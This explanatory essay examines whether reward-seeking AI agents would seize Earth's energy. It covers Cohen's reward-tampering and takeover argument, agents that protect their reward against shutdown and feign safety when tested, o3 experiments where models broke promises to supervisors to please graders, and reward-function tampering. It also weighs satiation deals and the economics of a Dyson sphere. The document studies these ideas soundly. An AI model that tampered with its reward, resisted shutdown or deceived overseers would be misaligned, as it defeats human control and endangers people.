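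Cohen also estimates how likely the assumptions are to fail, deliberately biasing his figures towards optimism. He gives a 40% chance that Assumption 2 fails for at least 40% of the very advanced agents built by people who aren't trying to avoid the problem, and a 5% chance that Assumption 6 fails for at least 1% of them. After adding other routes to survival, such as laws against building these agents, he estimates at least a 39% chance of catastrophe. These figures are one researcher's judgements, made for a prize competition about such probabilities.

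### Where scarcity comes in

The six assumptions describe an agent that takes control of its reward and can defeat anyone who tries to stop it. None of them is about energy. To conclude that humans would have no energy left for growing food, Cohen must also assume that extra energy always makes the agent's reward safer and that humans need some of the same energy.

Cohen and his co-authors support the first of these with a list of things that could damage the camera, including asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans. One of the podcast's hosts suggested that the agent could simply seal its room and keep showing itself pieces of paper. Cohen replied, "But what if a comet comes?" He later stated the premise more generally on the Center for AI Policy podcast, saying that the probability of an interruption never falls to zero and that the agent can always reduce it by spending more energy.

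Suppose the agent plans over T years and can earn a reward of at most 1 per year. Let ε(E) be the probability that something destroys its reward if it spends an amount of energy E on protection. If a failure would cost it everything, then:

expected reward = T × (1 − ε(E))

In Cohen's example, T is a million years and the agent can raise its probability of full reward from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. Its expected reward rises from 999,999 to 999,999.9 years' worth, a gain of 0.9 years. (If failure were equally likely to come at any time, a failure would remove only half the total reward on average, and the gain would be 0.45 years.) Another tenfold reduction in risk would add 0.09 years, or about 33 days, and the one after that about three days.

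The gains shrink quickly, but the formula subtracts nothing for the energy spent. The agent would therefore use a planet's whole energy supply to gain three days of expected reward if it had no better use for that energy. Cohen remarks that people intuitively feel that spending energy is bad, but that it is unclear how to build this into an agent. A ceiling on reward doesn't limit the agent's demand for energy, because the agent never becomes completely certain of staying at the ceiling.

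The agent would lose very little reward by leaving some energy for humans. Suppose the remaining risk is one in ten million and is inversely proportional to the energy the agent spends on protection. Leaving a thousandth of that energy to humans would then reduce its expected reward over the million years by about 53 minutes' worth. In Cohen's argument, humans still lose their food supply because the agent places no value on their survival, so it would take the energy even for a gain this small. This calculation ignores any danger humans might pose to the agent.

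The claim that more energy always reduces the risk is also doubtful. Cohen himself says that once an agent is almost certain of its reward, it has reason to avoid untried actions, because they might go wrong. If covering another continent with solar panels had a one-in-a-million chance of wrecking the camera, the agent would not do it to remove a risk of one in ten million. The premise holds only if the agent always has a use for extra energy that removes more risk than it adds. Cohen gives plausible examples, such as defences against comets, but does not prove that such uses never run out.

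### The same agent with unlimited energy

If energy were endless, the agent would still put the paper in front of the camera and protect it, but this would not use up the energy humans need for food. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) likewise treats the incentive to control the reward channel as a source of confrontation separate from any desire for more physical resources.

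Unlimited energy would also leave the agent without a best plan, even though its reward has a ceiling, because using more energy for protection would always make the reward slightly safer. An observer therefore couldn't predict how much energy the agent would use, but could still predict what it would use the energy for. This makes the agent somewhat more predictable than Cohen's phrase "extremely uncertain" suggests.

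One of the hosts asked whether the danger came from the agent's confusion about its reward or only from the risk that someone might interfere. Cohen answered that an agent convinced of the distal hypothesis might also seek power, to keep the world good. By assumption, though, the box measures how good the world is, so this agent would have a reason to leave people enough energy to live well. Either agent could want unlimited energy, but the proximal hypothesis matters because it removes human welfare from the agent's goal.

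### Altering its own memory

Another host argued that an agent able to build a comet defence could surely alter its own code, which sounds much easier than taking over the world. It could set the memory cell that records its reward to the maximum and leave everyone else alone.

Cohen agreed that an agent might conclude that reward depends on a memory cell, but denied that this would make the agent harmless. People would notice that the system had stopped doing its job and might switch it off the next day, leaving it with one day of full reward when it could have had a million years. The agent would therefore have to protect the computer that contains the cell, just as it would have protected the camera. Protecting the computer from every possible interruption could take any amount of energy, even though changing the cell takes hardly any.

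Cohen also considered whether the agent might erase its memories of low reward. He argued that no hypothesis consistent with the agent's past observations would imply that forgetting increases reward.

The host still thought that an agent would probably hack itself first, because that is easier. An impatient or careless agent might well do so, and its owners could then shut it down with little loss. Cohen's answer applies only to an agent that already plans far ahead and foresees being switched off.

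### Whether a takeover is possible

Cohen accepts that taking over the world seems hard. He does not expect human-level AI to manage it, except by helping to build something more advanced. He agreed with the host that large groups of people have tried and failed, but he puts the burden of proof on anyone who says a far more capable agent couldn't find a way.

This part of the argument has the weakest support, since people may fail to rule something out simply because they know too little about it. Assumption 5 says only that achievements that cannot be ruled out are "probably" possible, and Cohen has designed a setup meant to make one such achievement impossible. An agent and its human operator work in a sealed room, and the agent cares only about reward it receives before the door opens. It can exchange text with the operator, but it cannot affect the outside world until the door opens,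 when the period it cares about is over.

Cohen would expect an agent that could not take over to behave well, because anything that looked bad would get it switched off and reduce its long-run reward. In his forecast, scarcity gives the agent a motive to take energy from humans whatever its abilities, but it would cooperate below a certain level of ability and seize the energy above it. Good behaviour by weaker agents would therefore be little evidence of how stronger ones would behave. Cohen adds that an agent able to recognise a safety test would have a reason to pretend to be safe.

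### Whether trained agents aim at reward

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* challenged a more basic premise, arguing that reinforcement learning does not generally produce agents that value reward for its own sake. In common training methods, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the robot becomes more likely to notice rubbish and pick it up, but it doesn't automatically start to care about the button.

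The robot might later learn what the button does. But if it pressed the button itself, it would gradually come to care about pressing buttons and stop clearing up rubbish. A robot that cares about clearing up rubbish therefore has a reason not to press it. Turner thinks people usually avoid wireheading for a similar reason.

Turner concedes that AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal of a reward-maximising agent, would kill people and then wirehead forever. The disagreement is over whether real training produces anything like AIXI. Turner points out that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet most people don't make that their goal. Selecting agents for high reward might similarly produce agents that care about something else.

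Cohen replies that an agent can't become extremely good at earning reward in general without trying to. He imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games 50 times each. To do well, it has to quickly work out what raises the score in each game and do it. It must treat the score as evidence about its goal, and it could interfere with that evidence. He also considers evolution a poor comparison for training. Evolution selects only among people who have lived, so it could not have adapted humans to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a model of the world can test an agent's behaviour in hypothetical situations and discard whatever would earn less reward.

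The video game examples show that a capable agent must sometimes pursue reward deliberately, but not that it would want to secure reward for a million years. A person learning a new game also watches the score closely, and then stops playing. Cohen's conclusion about energy requires an agent that kept valuing the score after the game had served its purpose.

Even if Turner is right, the agent might still be dangerous. The essay quotes another researcher, Quintin Pope, as saying that an AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to prevent anyone from changing its values. It would then be protecting its actual goal, such as clearing up rubbish, and the amount of energy it wanted would depend on how much it could use for that goal.

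### Reward-seeking in current models

On the Center for AI Policy podcast, Cohen described chatbots as reinforcement learners, but not very strong ones, because most of their ability came from imitating human text. Companies have since trained models with much more reinforcement learning, and researchers have begun to measure whether this makes the models seek reward.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in training, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the automatic grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task.

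| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. A test in which models could falsify reports gave a similar result. The researchers also taught models that the grader and other authorities preferred different styles of code. On average across 14 coding tests, the models sided with the grader more as training went on, while their preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The increase was uncertain in some of the tests.

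In a later update, Turner distinguishes this kind of behaviour from tampering. In an Anthropic experiment called *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a model that researchers had gradually nudged towards modifying its own reward function did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than it seemed in 2022, partly because language models already know about reward before reinforcement learning begins. But Turner still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a system that reliably chooses reward over completing its task and tries to influence the reward signal.

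The o3 results don't contradict that prediction, because the models pleased the grader and did not seize control of it. They are, however, evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning leaves models indifferent to what earns reward. Højmark and colleagues note that their method can't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or uses it to get something else, such as avoiding modification. Cohen's long-run forecast depends on that difference, because a model that uses approval to get something else has no reason to keep seeking it once it stops being useful.

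The forecast also depends on how far ahead a reward-seeking model looks, since a model that cared only about its current episode would have no use for a comet defence. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes models that care about the reward following a single action, models that care about reward over one training episode, and models that want influence once deployed. The o3 experiment did not measure how far ahead the models cared about reward.

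## Which goals a limited amount of resources can satisfy

How much energy an agent wants depends on how quickly extra energy stops helping it. A drone with one pizza to deliver doesn't need a second full battery, but an agent guarding its reward can always use more energy. Let u(x) be the highest expected utility an agent can get from x units of a resource. The table shows four ways u(x) can grow, with the number of units the agent would take if taking them had no downside and the number it would take if each one reduced its utility by 0.01.

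| How utility grows | Formula | Example | Units taken if free | Units taken at a cost of 0.01 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearly | u(x) = x | An agent that makes one paperclip per unit | All it can reach | All it can reach |
| More and more slowly, without a ceiling | u(x) = √x | An agent that values every extra digit in the largest prime number it has found, when longer primes take more work to find | All it can reach | 2,500 |
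| Towards a ceiling it never reaches | u(x) = 1 − 10⁻ˣ | An agent guarding a reward, when each unit of protection cuts the risk of loss tenfold | All it can reach | 2 |
| Up to a ceiling it reaches | u(x) = x/5 up to 5 units, then 1 | A drone whose only delivery is worth more the closer it gets, and which needs 5 units to arrive | 5 | 5 |

The last two columns follow from a single rule. The agent takes another unit as long as the expected utility it adds exceeds its cost, c:

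take unit n if u(n) − u(n − 1) > c

Every paperclip is worth 1, so the paperclip maker never stops. For the prime hunter, the 2,500th unit adds just over 0.01 and the 2,501st adds just under 0.01. For the guard, the second unit adds 0.09 and the third adds 0.009.

If extra units of energy are free, only the drone stops taking more. Diminishing returns therefore limit an agent's demand only when it loses something by taking more, since otherwise even a tiny gain is worthwhile. The loss could be a penalty its designers wrote into its goal, or the value of another use for the same energy. An agent with a single goal, and more energy than its other tasks can absorb, may face neither loss.

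### When the agent stops

Take Cohen's agent again, with up to one unit of utility a year for a million years. Suppose that without protection it is certain to lose everything, and that each unit of energy spent on protection cuts that risk tenfold. With n units, its expected utility is:

EU(n) = 10⁶ × (1 − 10⁻ⁿ)

The nth unit therefore adds 9 × 10⁶⁻ⁿ. The table compares this with the gain to an impatient agent, which values each year's utility at 90% of the previous year's. For that agent, the whole million years is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or about 10.

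| Unit of energy | Gain to the patient agent (total value 10⁶) | Gain to the impatient agent (total value 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 900,000 | 9 |
| 2nd | 90,000 | 0.9 |
| 3rd | 9,000 | 0.09 |
| 4th | 900 | 0.009 |
| 8th | 0.09 | 0.0000009 |
| 9th | 0.009 | 0.00000009 |

If energy costs nothing, neither agent ever stops, since every number in the table is above zero. At a cost of 0.01 per unit, the patient agent stops after 8 units and the impatient one after 3.

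The exact size of the penalty hardly matters here. If it were a million times smaller, the patient agent would stop after 14 units instead of 8. Designers would need to include a penalty, but they wouldn't have to set it precisely. This result depends on how steeply the risk falls, however. If n units of energy left a risk of 1/(n + 1), the patient agent would take about 10,000 units with a penalty of 0.01, and the impatient one about 30.

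Cohen called it unclear how to build a penalty for energy use into an agent, and the outcome in this example depends almost entirely on that penalty. The camera argument applies to the obvious method, which is to meter the agent's energy use and subtract the reading from its reward, because an agent that learns about its reward from a meter has a reason to interfere with the meter.

### Goals with several parts

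Real systems may have many goals at once. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a single insatiable goal makes the whole set insatiable. A diver who runs short of oxygen will fight to reach the surface but does not stockpile canisters at home, so the desire for oxygen can be satisfied. If the diver also wants to make the world better, and could always make it slightly better, the diver's desires as a whole have no limit.

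Even a weak insatiable goal can lead an agent to take everything it can reach, if using resources doesn't lower its utility. Suppose the drone in the first table also values paperclips, at a billionth of a unit of utility each. It spends its first five units of energy on the delivery and everything else it can reach on paperclips. But if using each unit of energy lowers its utility by 0.01, paperclips are not worth making, and the drone stops at five. So a weak insatiable goal matters only for an agent that can take resources with almost no loss of utility. The essay is about superintelligent AI, which might be in that position, but a weaker system that risks being switched off for taking too much is not.

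The essay's second argument resembles Cohen's about the camera. An AI that wanted only for one particular car to be red would need just a tin of paint, but it could still spend extra energy on making sure the car was red and on defences to stop anyone from painting it blue. A goal that looks satiable then behaves like one with an upper limit the agent never reaches.

A satiable goal can still require enormous resources. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that an AI might be content with a solar system or a galaxy. The five units in the table's formula could be five solar systems or five galaxies.

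### Settling for good enough

Designers could try to avoid the problem by building agents that don't maximise. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" in the 1950s for choosing a good enough option instead of searching for the best one. A satisficing agent accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches some threshold. If the patient agent's threshold were 999,999, six units of energy would be enough.

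However, a plan using six million units would also pass. *unoptimised vs antioptimised*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes satisficers as having only a limited drive to transform the universe, but no penalty for doing so. Transforming it might sometimes even help them meet their goal. For example, the easiest way to reach the threshold might be to write a short program that maximises the same utility function and let it run. The maximiser would easily pass the threshold, so the satisficer would accept this plan. The satisficer might then do nothing more, while the maximiser took every unit of energy within reach.

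The essay concludes that a safe design has to be "anti-optimised", meaning that transforming the universe scores worse than lazily achieving the goal. One way would be for the agent to choose the passing plan that uses the least energy. It would then stop at six units. However, the count would have to include the energy used by anything the agent builds, persuades or sets in motion, for as long as that use continues. Otherwise, building the maximiser might count as the plan that uses the least energy.

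*It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, also from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is pessimistic about any such design. It argues that pushing the world towards a goal is a simpler and more stable basis for planning than pushing only a little and without building anything that pushes harder. The essay presents this as a recurring lesson of research on the problem, not as a proof. *Can we just make it lazy?*, from the same site, adds that companies competing for customers have little reason to make an AI that is lazy about requests, because customers don't want one.

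A satisficer also becomes harder to predict as resources become more plentiful, like the agent with free energy in the Bit Universe. If exactly six units of energy exist, the patient agent with a threshold of 999,999 has to use them all. If a million units exist, it could use any number from six to a million, and its goal does not determine which. This unpredictability is both a drawback and a benefit of the design, because some of the plans the agent might choose are harmless and others are not.

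On Hear This Idea, Cohen discussed a more precise compromise from a paper by Jessica Taylor. A "quantiliser" imitates a person, but chooses at random from the best part of what that person might do, such as the top tenth by reward. Choosing from the top tenth makes any given action at most ten times more likely than it was for the person. If the person had a one in a million chance of doing something disastrous, the quantiliser has at most a one in 100,000 chance.

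Cohen thought that choosing from the top trillionth could be very useful and still unlikely to end in a takeover, provided the imitation was exact. But a good predictor always has some uncertainty about what a person will do in a new situation, so it gives small probabilities to many actions that no human would take. Choosing from the top trillionth can multiply an action's probability by up to a trillion. An action given a one-in-a-million chance, only because the predictor couldn't rule it out, might then become nearly certain. At that point, Cohen said, the system is just optimising. He suggested building an imitator that acts only when it is confident about what a human would do, and otherwise asks for more demonstrations.

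### Discounting and short horizons

In the worked example, discounting reduced the agent's demand from eight units to three, but only because each unit had a cost. When energy is free, an impatient agent wants as much as a patient one, because discounting shrinks each gain but never to zero.

Timing also matters. In the example, the agent spends resources on protection now and benefits over many years, so impatience makes protection less attractive. Impatience would not prevent the spacecraft launches in the distant future in Bostrom's argument, because the agent would use the resources and receive the benefits at about the same time.

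In a stricter version, the agent cares only about what happens within a fixed period. Cohen found it hard to imagine an agent taking over the world if it cared only about its reward in the next hour. But he pointed out that if the hour ends when a timer sends a signal, an agent that can break the timer can make the hour last as long as it likes. Designers should therefore ask how long the agent would need to break the timer, which may be much less time than it would need to take over the world.

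Cohen explained that an agent with a short horizon could learn from all its previous episodes while caring only about the reward in the current one, because how much of the past it learns from and how much of the future it cares about are separate choices. But a short horizon limits the work an agent can do. An agent that cares only about the next hour has no motive of its own to lay the groundwork for a result that will take a year. Cohen said that lengthening the horizon to get more useful behaviour made him nervous.

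### Risk aversion

An agent whose utility grows more and more slowly as it gains resources is also averse to gambling with them. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) use power as an example in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. They expect most people to prefer certain control over their own life to a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none, even though both options give control over one life on average.

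Risk aversion could make an agent content with a modest share. Suppose it can have 10 units for certain or try to seize all 100, ending up with nothing if it fails. It should try only if its chance of success, p, satisfies:

p × u(100) > u(10)

Suppose four AI agents each have 10 of 100 units of resources and can try to take the other 90, but lose everything if they fail. The paperclip maker, whose utility is proportional to its resources, should try if its chance of success is above 10%. The prime hunter, whose utility is √x, needs a chance of almost 32%. The guard already has excellent protection with 10 units, so it should try only if success is nearly certain. The drone needs only five units, so it has no reason to try. If taking the other 90 units were safe, the first three would do it and the drone would be indifferent.

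The calculation assumes that the 10 units are secure. If the agent thought that humans might later take them back or switch it off, keeping its share would also be a gamble, and a risk-averse agent might choose a takeover as the safer option. Risk aversion makes an agent reluctant to start a fight it could lose, but it can also make the agent eager to remove every danger to what it has, which is why the guard builds defences against comets.

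Cohen proposed a different kind of caution, based on the agent's beliefs rather than the shape of its utility function. His "pessimistic" agent considers many theories of the world that fit its experience, and judges each plan by the theory under which that plan turns out worst. A radically new plan, such as one that kills everyone, is likely to look bad under at least one of those theories. If every option looks bad, the agent lets a human mentor act instead and learns from what the mentor does.

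Cohen showed that an idealised pessimistic agent eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor, and he expects that it could do better. It is still unclear how many theories the agent should consider. It may miss the danger in a plan if it considers too few, but considering too many may keep it from ever departing from what the mentor would do. Pessimism also doesn't limit energy use directly. If the mentor regularly builds power stations, the agent may have no reason to avoid building another, since doing so would not be new.

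### Goals cheap enough to satisfy by agreement

If a goal needs only a small amount of resources, the people who control those resources can provide them. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn call values that a limited amount of resources would satisfy "resource-satiable values". Some of these have little support but no direct opponents, and lose out to more popular values only because resources are scarce. Bostrom and his coauthors recommend giving such values the small share they need once society is rich enough.

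Bostrom and colleagues' main example of a satiable goal is a guaranteed income of $40,000 a year for everyone. They calculate that this would take 5% of world output if the economy were 50 to 75 times larger than in 2017, which is about six doublings. Because the demand is fixed, that share would fall with every further doubling. If everyone's goals were like this, growth could eventually make finite resources enough for all. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, an essay on cooperation during a great expansion of resources, likewise lists satiable desires among the things that weaken the motive to grab a larger share.

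In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) consider a conflict over resources between humans and digital minds that could get far more well-being from the same resources. They compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to the digital minds, and giving the digital minds 99.99% and humans 0.01%. Measured by total well-being, the third option is about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. They suggest that ordinary humans may find it more than 90% as desirable as having everything, because total wealth would be astronomical.

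The second figure depends on a strong assumption about human goals. If human utility grew with the square root of resources, 0.01% of the total would provide only 1% of the utility of having all of it. If utility grew with the logarithm of resources, 0.01% would provide 90% of the utility only if the total were 10⁴⁰ times larger than the amount that provides zero utility. The figure is much easier to justify if a small share of the resources can satisfy human goals fully or almost fully.

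It is uncertain whether the benefit humans get from additional resources levels off. Shulman and Bostrom (2021), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue in detail that digital minds could gain far more than humans from each unit of resources. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, a commentary on that paper, objects that the claim about human benefit levelling off lacks a similar argument. It points to an earlier paper in which Bostrom suggested that an advanced civilisation might invent new, resource-intensive ways for humans to be extremely well off. In that case, human demand for resources could grow with supply.

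Satiable goals could make AI systems easier to bargain with. In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Shulman (2010) considered systems that might defeat humanity but could not be confident of it. Such a system would compare what it expected from cooperating with what it expected from attacking, given that an attack might fail. Shulman suggested that if nobody could make AI systems reliably safe, developers might still reduce the danger by building ones whose demands could be satisfied with few resources, and by credibly promising to satisfy them.

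Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* turns this suggestion into a procedure. Its main candidate for satiation is a system that wants high scores from its grader and doesn't mind whether they affect the deployed model. Developers could, at very little expense, give it a high score and even use that score to update a copy that they never deploy.

To find the right payment, developers would offer the system a choice between two options. The first is a guaranteed payment, perhaps with a bonus for good work. The second is a 99% chance of the cheap outcome the system likes best and a 1% chance of a neutral outcome, such as an average score. The developers would adjust the guaranteed payment until the system was roughly indifferent between the two. They would then give the system that payment for every task unless they caught it undermining their control.

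Suppose the system wants only outcomes that require few resources, and it loses what the developers promised it if it tries to take control and fails. It should then try only if its chance of success exceeds 0.99 × q, where q is the probability that the developers will keep their promise. This threshold is 99% if the system trusts them completely and 79.2% if it thinks there is an 80% chance that they will. Whether it cooperates therefore depends on the developers' reputation as well as on how much they offer.

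Redwood Research lists three ways the arrangement could fail. The system might not believe the promise, it might be very confident of winning, or it might have goals that take a lot of resources to satisfy. In the last case, payment could be counterproductive. If modest desires supplied 90% of a system's unwanted motivation and ambitious ones 10%, then once the modest desires were satisfied, its remaining misbehaviour would come from the ambitious ones. The modest desires would still give it a reason not to risk its payment, so it would be more careful than a system with only ambitious goals.

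It is also hard to find out what a system wants. The essay reports two trials of the procedure on Claude 4.6 Opus, a model made by Anthropic. The model generally denied having preferences of its own. In one trial it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity with a $5 bonus for completing the task, and in the other it refused to choose. Two trials can't show whether the model had no preferences or chose not to reveal them. Some preferences also can't be tested honestly. If a system wanted its developers to store its weights permanently, they could not honestly offer storage for one task and withhold it for the next, because they will ultimately either store the weights or not.

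Redwood Research does not expect payment to work on AI systems vastly more powerful than humanity. Such a system would have little to lose by attacking, so deals are most useful while an attack might still fail.

### Unbounded goals and possibly unlimited resources

All these calculations treat expected utility as a definite number, but it may not be one if the agent's utility has no upper limit and the agent can't rule out ever larger supplies of resources.

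Suppose the paperclip maker does not know how much matter it can reach. It gives a probability of 1/2 to 2 units, 1/4 to 4 units, 1/8 to 8 units, and so on. If it turns everything into paperclips, its expected utility is:

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The sum grows without limit, although each possible supply is finite. A plan that wastes half the matter has an expected utility of 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + …, which also grows without limit. An agent that compares only the totals has no reason to prefer the efficient plan.

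A designer could reasonably add a rule that the agent should prefer a plan that does better whatever the supply is. That rule would settle this case, but it doesn't help with a plan that does well at some supply levels and badly at others. For example, a risky plan might gain 2 paperclips if there are 2 units, destroy 4 if there are 4, gain 8 if there are 8, and continue alternating in this way. Its expected utility is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, which doesn't converge, so the plan has no value. In the unlimited setting discussed earlier, by contrast, every plan had a value, although none was best.

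Diminishing returns only partly solve the problem. If the agent valued the logarithm (to base 2) of the number of paperclips, the first sum would be 2. But if it gave a probability of 1/2 to 4 units, 1/4 to 16, 1/8 to 256, and so on, squaring the supply each time, its expected utility would again be 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. Only a utility function with both an upper and a lower bound gives a finite expected utility whatever the agent believes.

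Peter de Blanc proved in 2007 that this problem doesn't depend on contrived beliefs. He considered an agent that gives some probability to every computable theory of its environment that fits what it has observed. If those probabilities don't shrink too fast and the agent's utility is unbounded and computable, the expected utility of every action is undefined. Roughly, this is because a short computer program can describe a gigantic number. As programs get longer, the theories they express become less probable, but the largest numbers they can describe grow much faster than the probabilities fall.

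Even when expected utility is finite, very unlikely outcomes can determine what an agent does. An agent whose utility is linear in paperclips would give up a certain 1,000 paperclips for a one-in-a-trillion chance of 10¹⁶, because the gamble yields 10,000 on average. If some far-fetched theory of physics allowed limitless energy, such an agent might devote itself to testing that theory, which would surprise people who had dismissed it.

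The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show how hard it is to avoid this. They imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket for ten years that works with a probability of 0.999, then for one for 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each exchange looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them, the person's chance of getting any extra life is less than one in 10²¹.

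Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of ranking gambles has at least one of three unattractive features. It may be reckless, ranking a tiny chance of something vast above a sure thing, however good. It may be timid, ranking a very slightly safer gamble above one with an arbitrarily larger payoff. Or it may be intransitive, ranking A above B and B above C, but not A above C.

Designers can stop an agent from chasing remote prospects of enormous gains by capping its utility, but the cap makes the agent timid and doesn't limit its demand for protection. The guard, for example, would rather make its reward a tiny bit safer than take a slightly riskier chance at anything larger.

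When an unbounded goal leaves expected utility undefined, the agent's goal and beliefs do not determine an action, so even an observer who knew them perfectly could not use them to predict what it would do. This differs from being unable to work out a chess program's next move, because the program's rules still determine one. A real system would still do something, because its software would have to cut the calculation short. Suppose it had to choose between the risky plan above and one certain to yield half a unit of utility. If it stopped after an odd number of terms, the risky plan would appear to be worth 1 and it would choose that plan. If it stopped after an even number, the risky plan would appear to be worth 0 and it would choose the certain one.

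This gives Cohen's "extremely uncertain" a stricter meaning than he may have intended, and it applies to fewer agents. If an agent's reward can't exceed 1 a year and it plans for a fixed number of years, its utility function is bounded, so its expected utility is always a definite number. The paperclip maker's expected utility may be undefined even if the universe is quite small, as long as the agent can't be sure that the universe is small.

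## Whether plentiful resources would lead agents to leave humans alone

An agent that could always use more energy might still spare the Earth if far more energy were available elsewhere. Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist at Tulane University, argued in *AI's Will Save Us All* (2015) that it would, because humans can live only in a thin layer of oxygen around one small planet, while machines will have the entire universe to expand into. He wrote that "AI's will leave the Earth, and never look back," and compared this with early humans leaving the East African Rift Valley, which he thought nobody wants to go back to.

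Tipler also gave a reason that doesn't depend on abundance. He argued that violence declines as technology advances because science needs a free and peaceful exchange of ideas, and that machines without this scientific attitude could not adapt to space. If so, humans would be safe even when resources were scarce. But this argument gives machines a reason to be peaceful only towards those whose ideas they need, and they might no longer need ideas from humans.

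### How much lies beyond the Earth

The figures for sunlight support Tipler's premise.

| Quantity | Power in watts | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun's total output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 1 |
| Sunlight that reaches the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Energy that 8 billion human bodies use, at 100 watts each | 8 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

An agent that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) would capture about 2.2 billion times the solar energy that reaches the Earth.

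The Earth is a negligible source of energy in the solar system but a major source of solid material. Jessica Taylor's *On Eating the Sun* (2025) points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, and considers it as raw material for computers. The Earth has only about 1/330,000 of the Sun's mass. But the Sun is mostly hydrogen and helium, and an agent might want rock and metal. The Earth has about half the mass of the four rocky planets, and the whole asteroid belt has less than a thousandth of the Earth's mass.

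### Taking from both places

Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that space may suit machines better, since computers might be easier to cool there and solar panels might work better in the asteroid belt. But an agent could take resources from both places, so an indifferent agent would still have reason to strip the Earth unless doing so used more resources than it yielded. They doubt that it would, since humans already get a surplus from the Earth with much weaker technology.

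Tipler's comparison with the Rift Valley has a similar weakness. Unlike a person who leaves a valley, a software agent can send copies of itself into space and keep running on Earth. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares prefer a comparison with chimpanzees. On the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that humans have plenty of land and many of them care about chimpanzees, yet people still destroy the animals' habitat for wood and farmland. People can use the chimpanzees' land as well as the land they already have.

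Plentiful resources elsewhere may protect the Earth for a while if the agent is short of equipment. A mining robot can't work on the Earth and on an asteroid at the same time, so using it on Earth means giving up whatever it could have mined on the asteroid. An agent with few robots would send them to the richest sites first and might not reach the Earth for a long time. This protection disappears once robots can build more robots, because the agent can then mine the poorer sites as well.

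In 2024, Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, considered an agent that builds a Dyson sphere but leaves a gap to keep the Earth in sunlight. The agent would give up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its energy. The same share of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to send a stranger $77, but he would do so only if he wanted to, so his wealth alone is no reason to expect it.

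One critic replied that Arnault has given roughly $100 million to charity, so very rich people do give away small shares of their wealth. Another objected that giving $77 to everyone on Earth would cost more than $600 billion, far more than Arnault has, whereas an agent would have only one Earth to spare. Neither objection refutes Yudkowsky's point, because Arnault chooses causes that matter to him, but they do show that a small gift is quite likely if the giver cares about the recipient at all.

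A large solar system wouldn't be enough to save humans from an indifferent agent. Yudkowsky adds that an agent that cared about humans wouldn't need one to keep them alive, since their bodies use only about 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

To keep people alive, an agent that enclosed the Sun with energy collectors would have to direct its waste heat away from the Earth as well as leave a gap for sunlight. Soares (2023) wrote in *But why would the AI kill us?* that the Earth would freeze if an agent enclosed the Sun. But collectors inside the Earth's orbit would give off the energy they used as heat, and much of it would still reach the Earth, so the planet might go dark without freezing. If the agent then let sunlight through a gap, the Earth would receive up to twice as much energy as it does now, which would warm it by roughly 50°C.

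### What sparing humans would cost

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, accepts that an agent with no concern for humans might kill them for resources. But in a comment on Soares's essay, he argues that this is unlikely to be the main danger, because the agent would gain little. He guesses that killing humans would increase its resources by between a trillionth and a billionth, which even a tiny preference for human survival could outweigh.

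To make the comparison exact, let v be the value the agent places on human survival, p the probability that someone else will reward it for sparing humans, b the value of that reward, and c the cost of sparing them. Each value is a fraction of the most utility the agent could achieve. It spares humans if:

v + p × b > c

If sparing humans meant giving up one billionth of everything an agent could achieve, the agent would spare them if it valued doing so at two billionths. An agent with no concern for humans would also spare them in exchange for a one-in-a-million chance of a reward worth 1/500 of everything it could achieve, because the expected value of that chance is also two billionths.

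Christiano thinks it quite likely that AI agents would care at least slightly about humans. He points out that people spend far more than a trillionth of humanity's income, or about $100 a year, on protecting the environment and on respecting gods they doubt exist. He argues that a trained AI's preferences will probably be as messy as a human's, with many separate parts, and that some small part may well favour the beings that created it. Carl Shulman wrote that he agreed with Christiano's comment "approximately in full".

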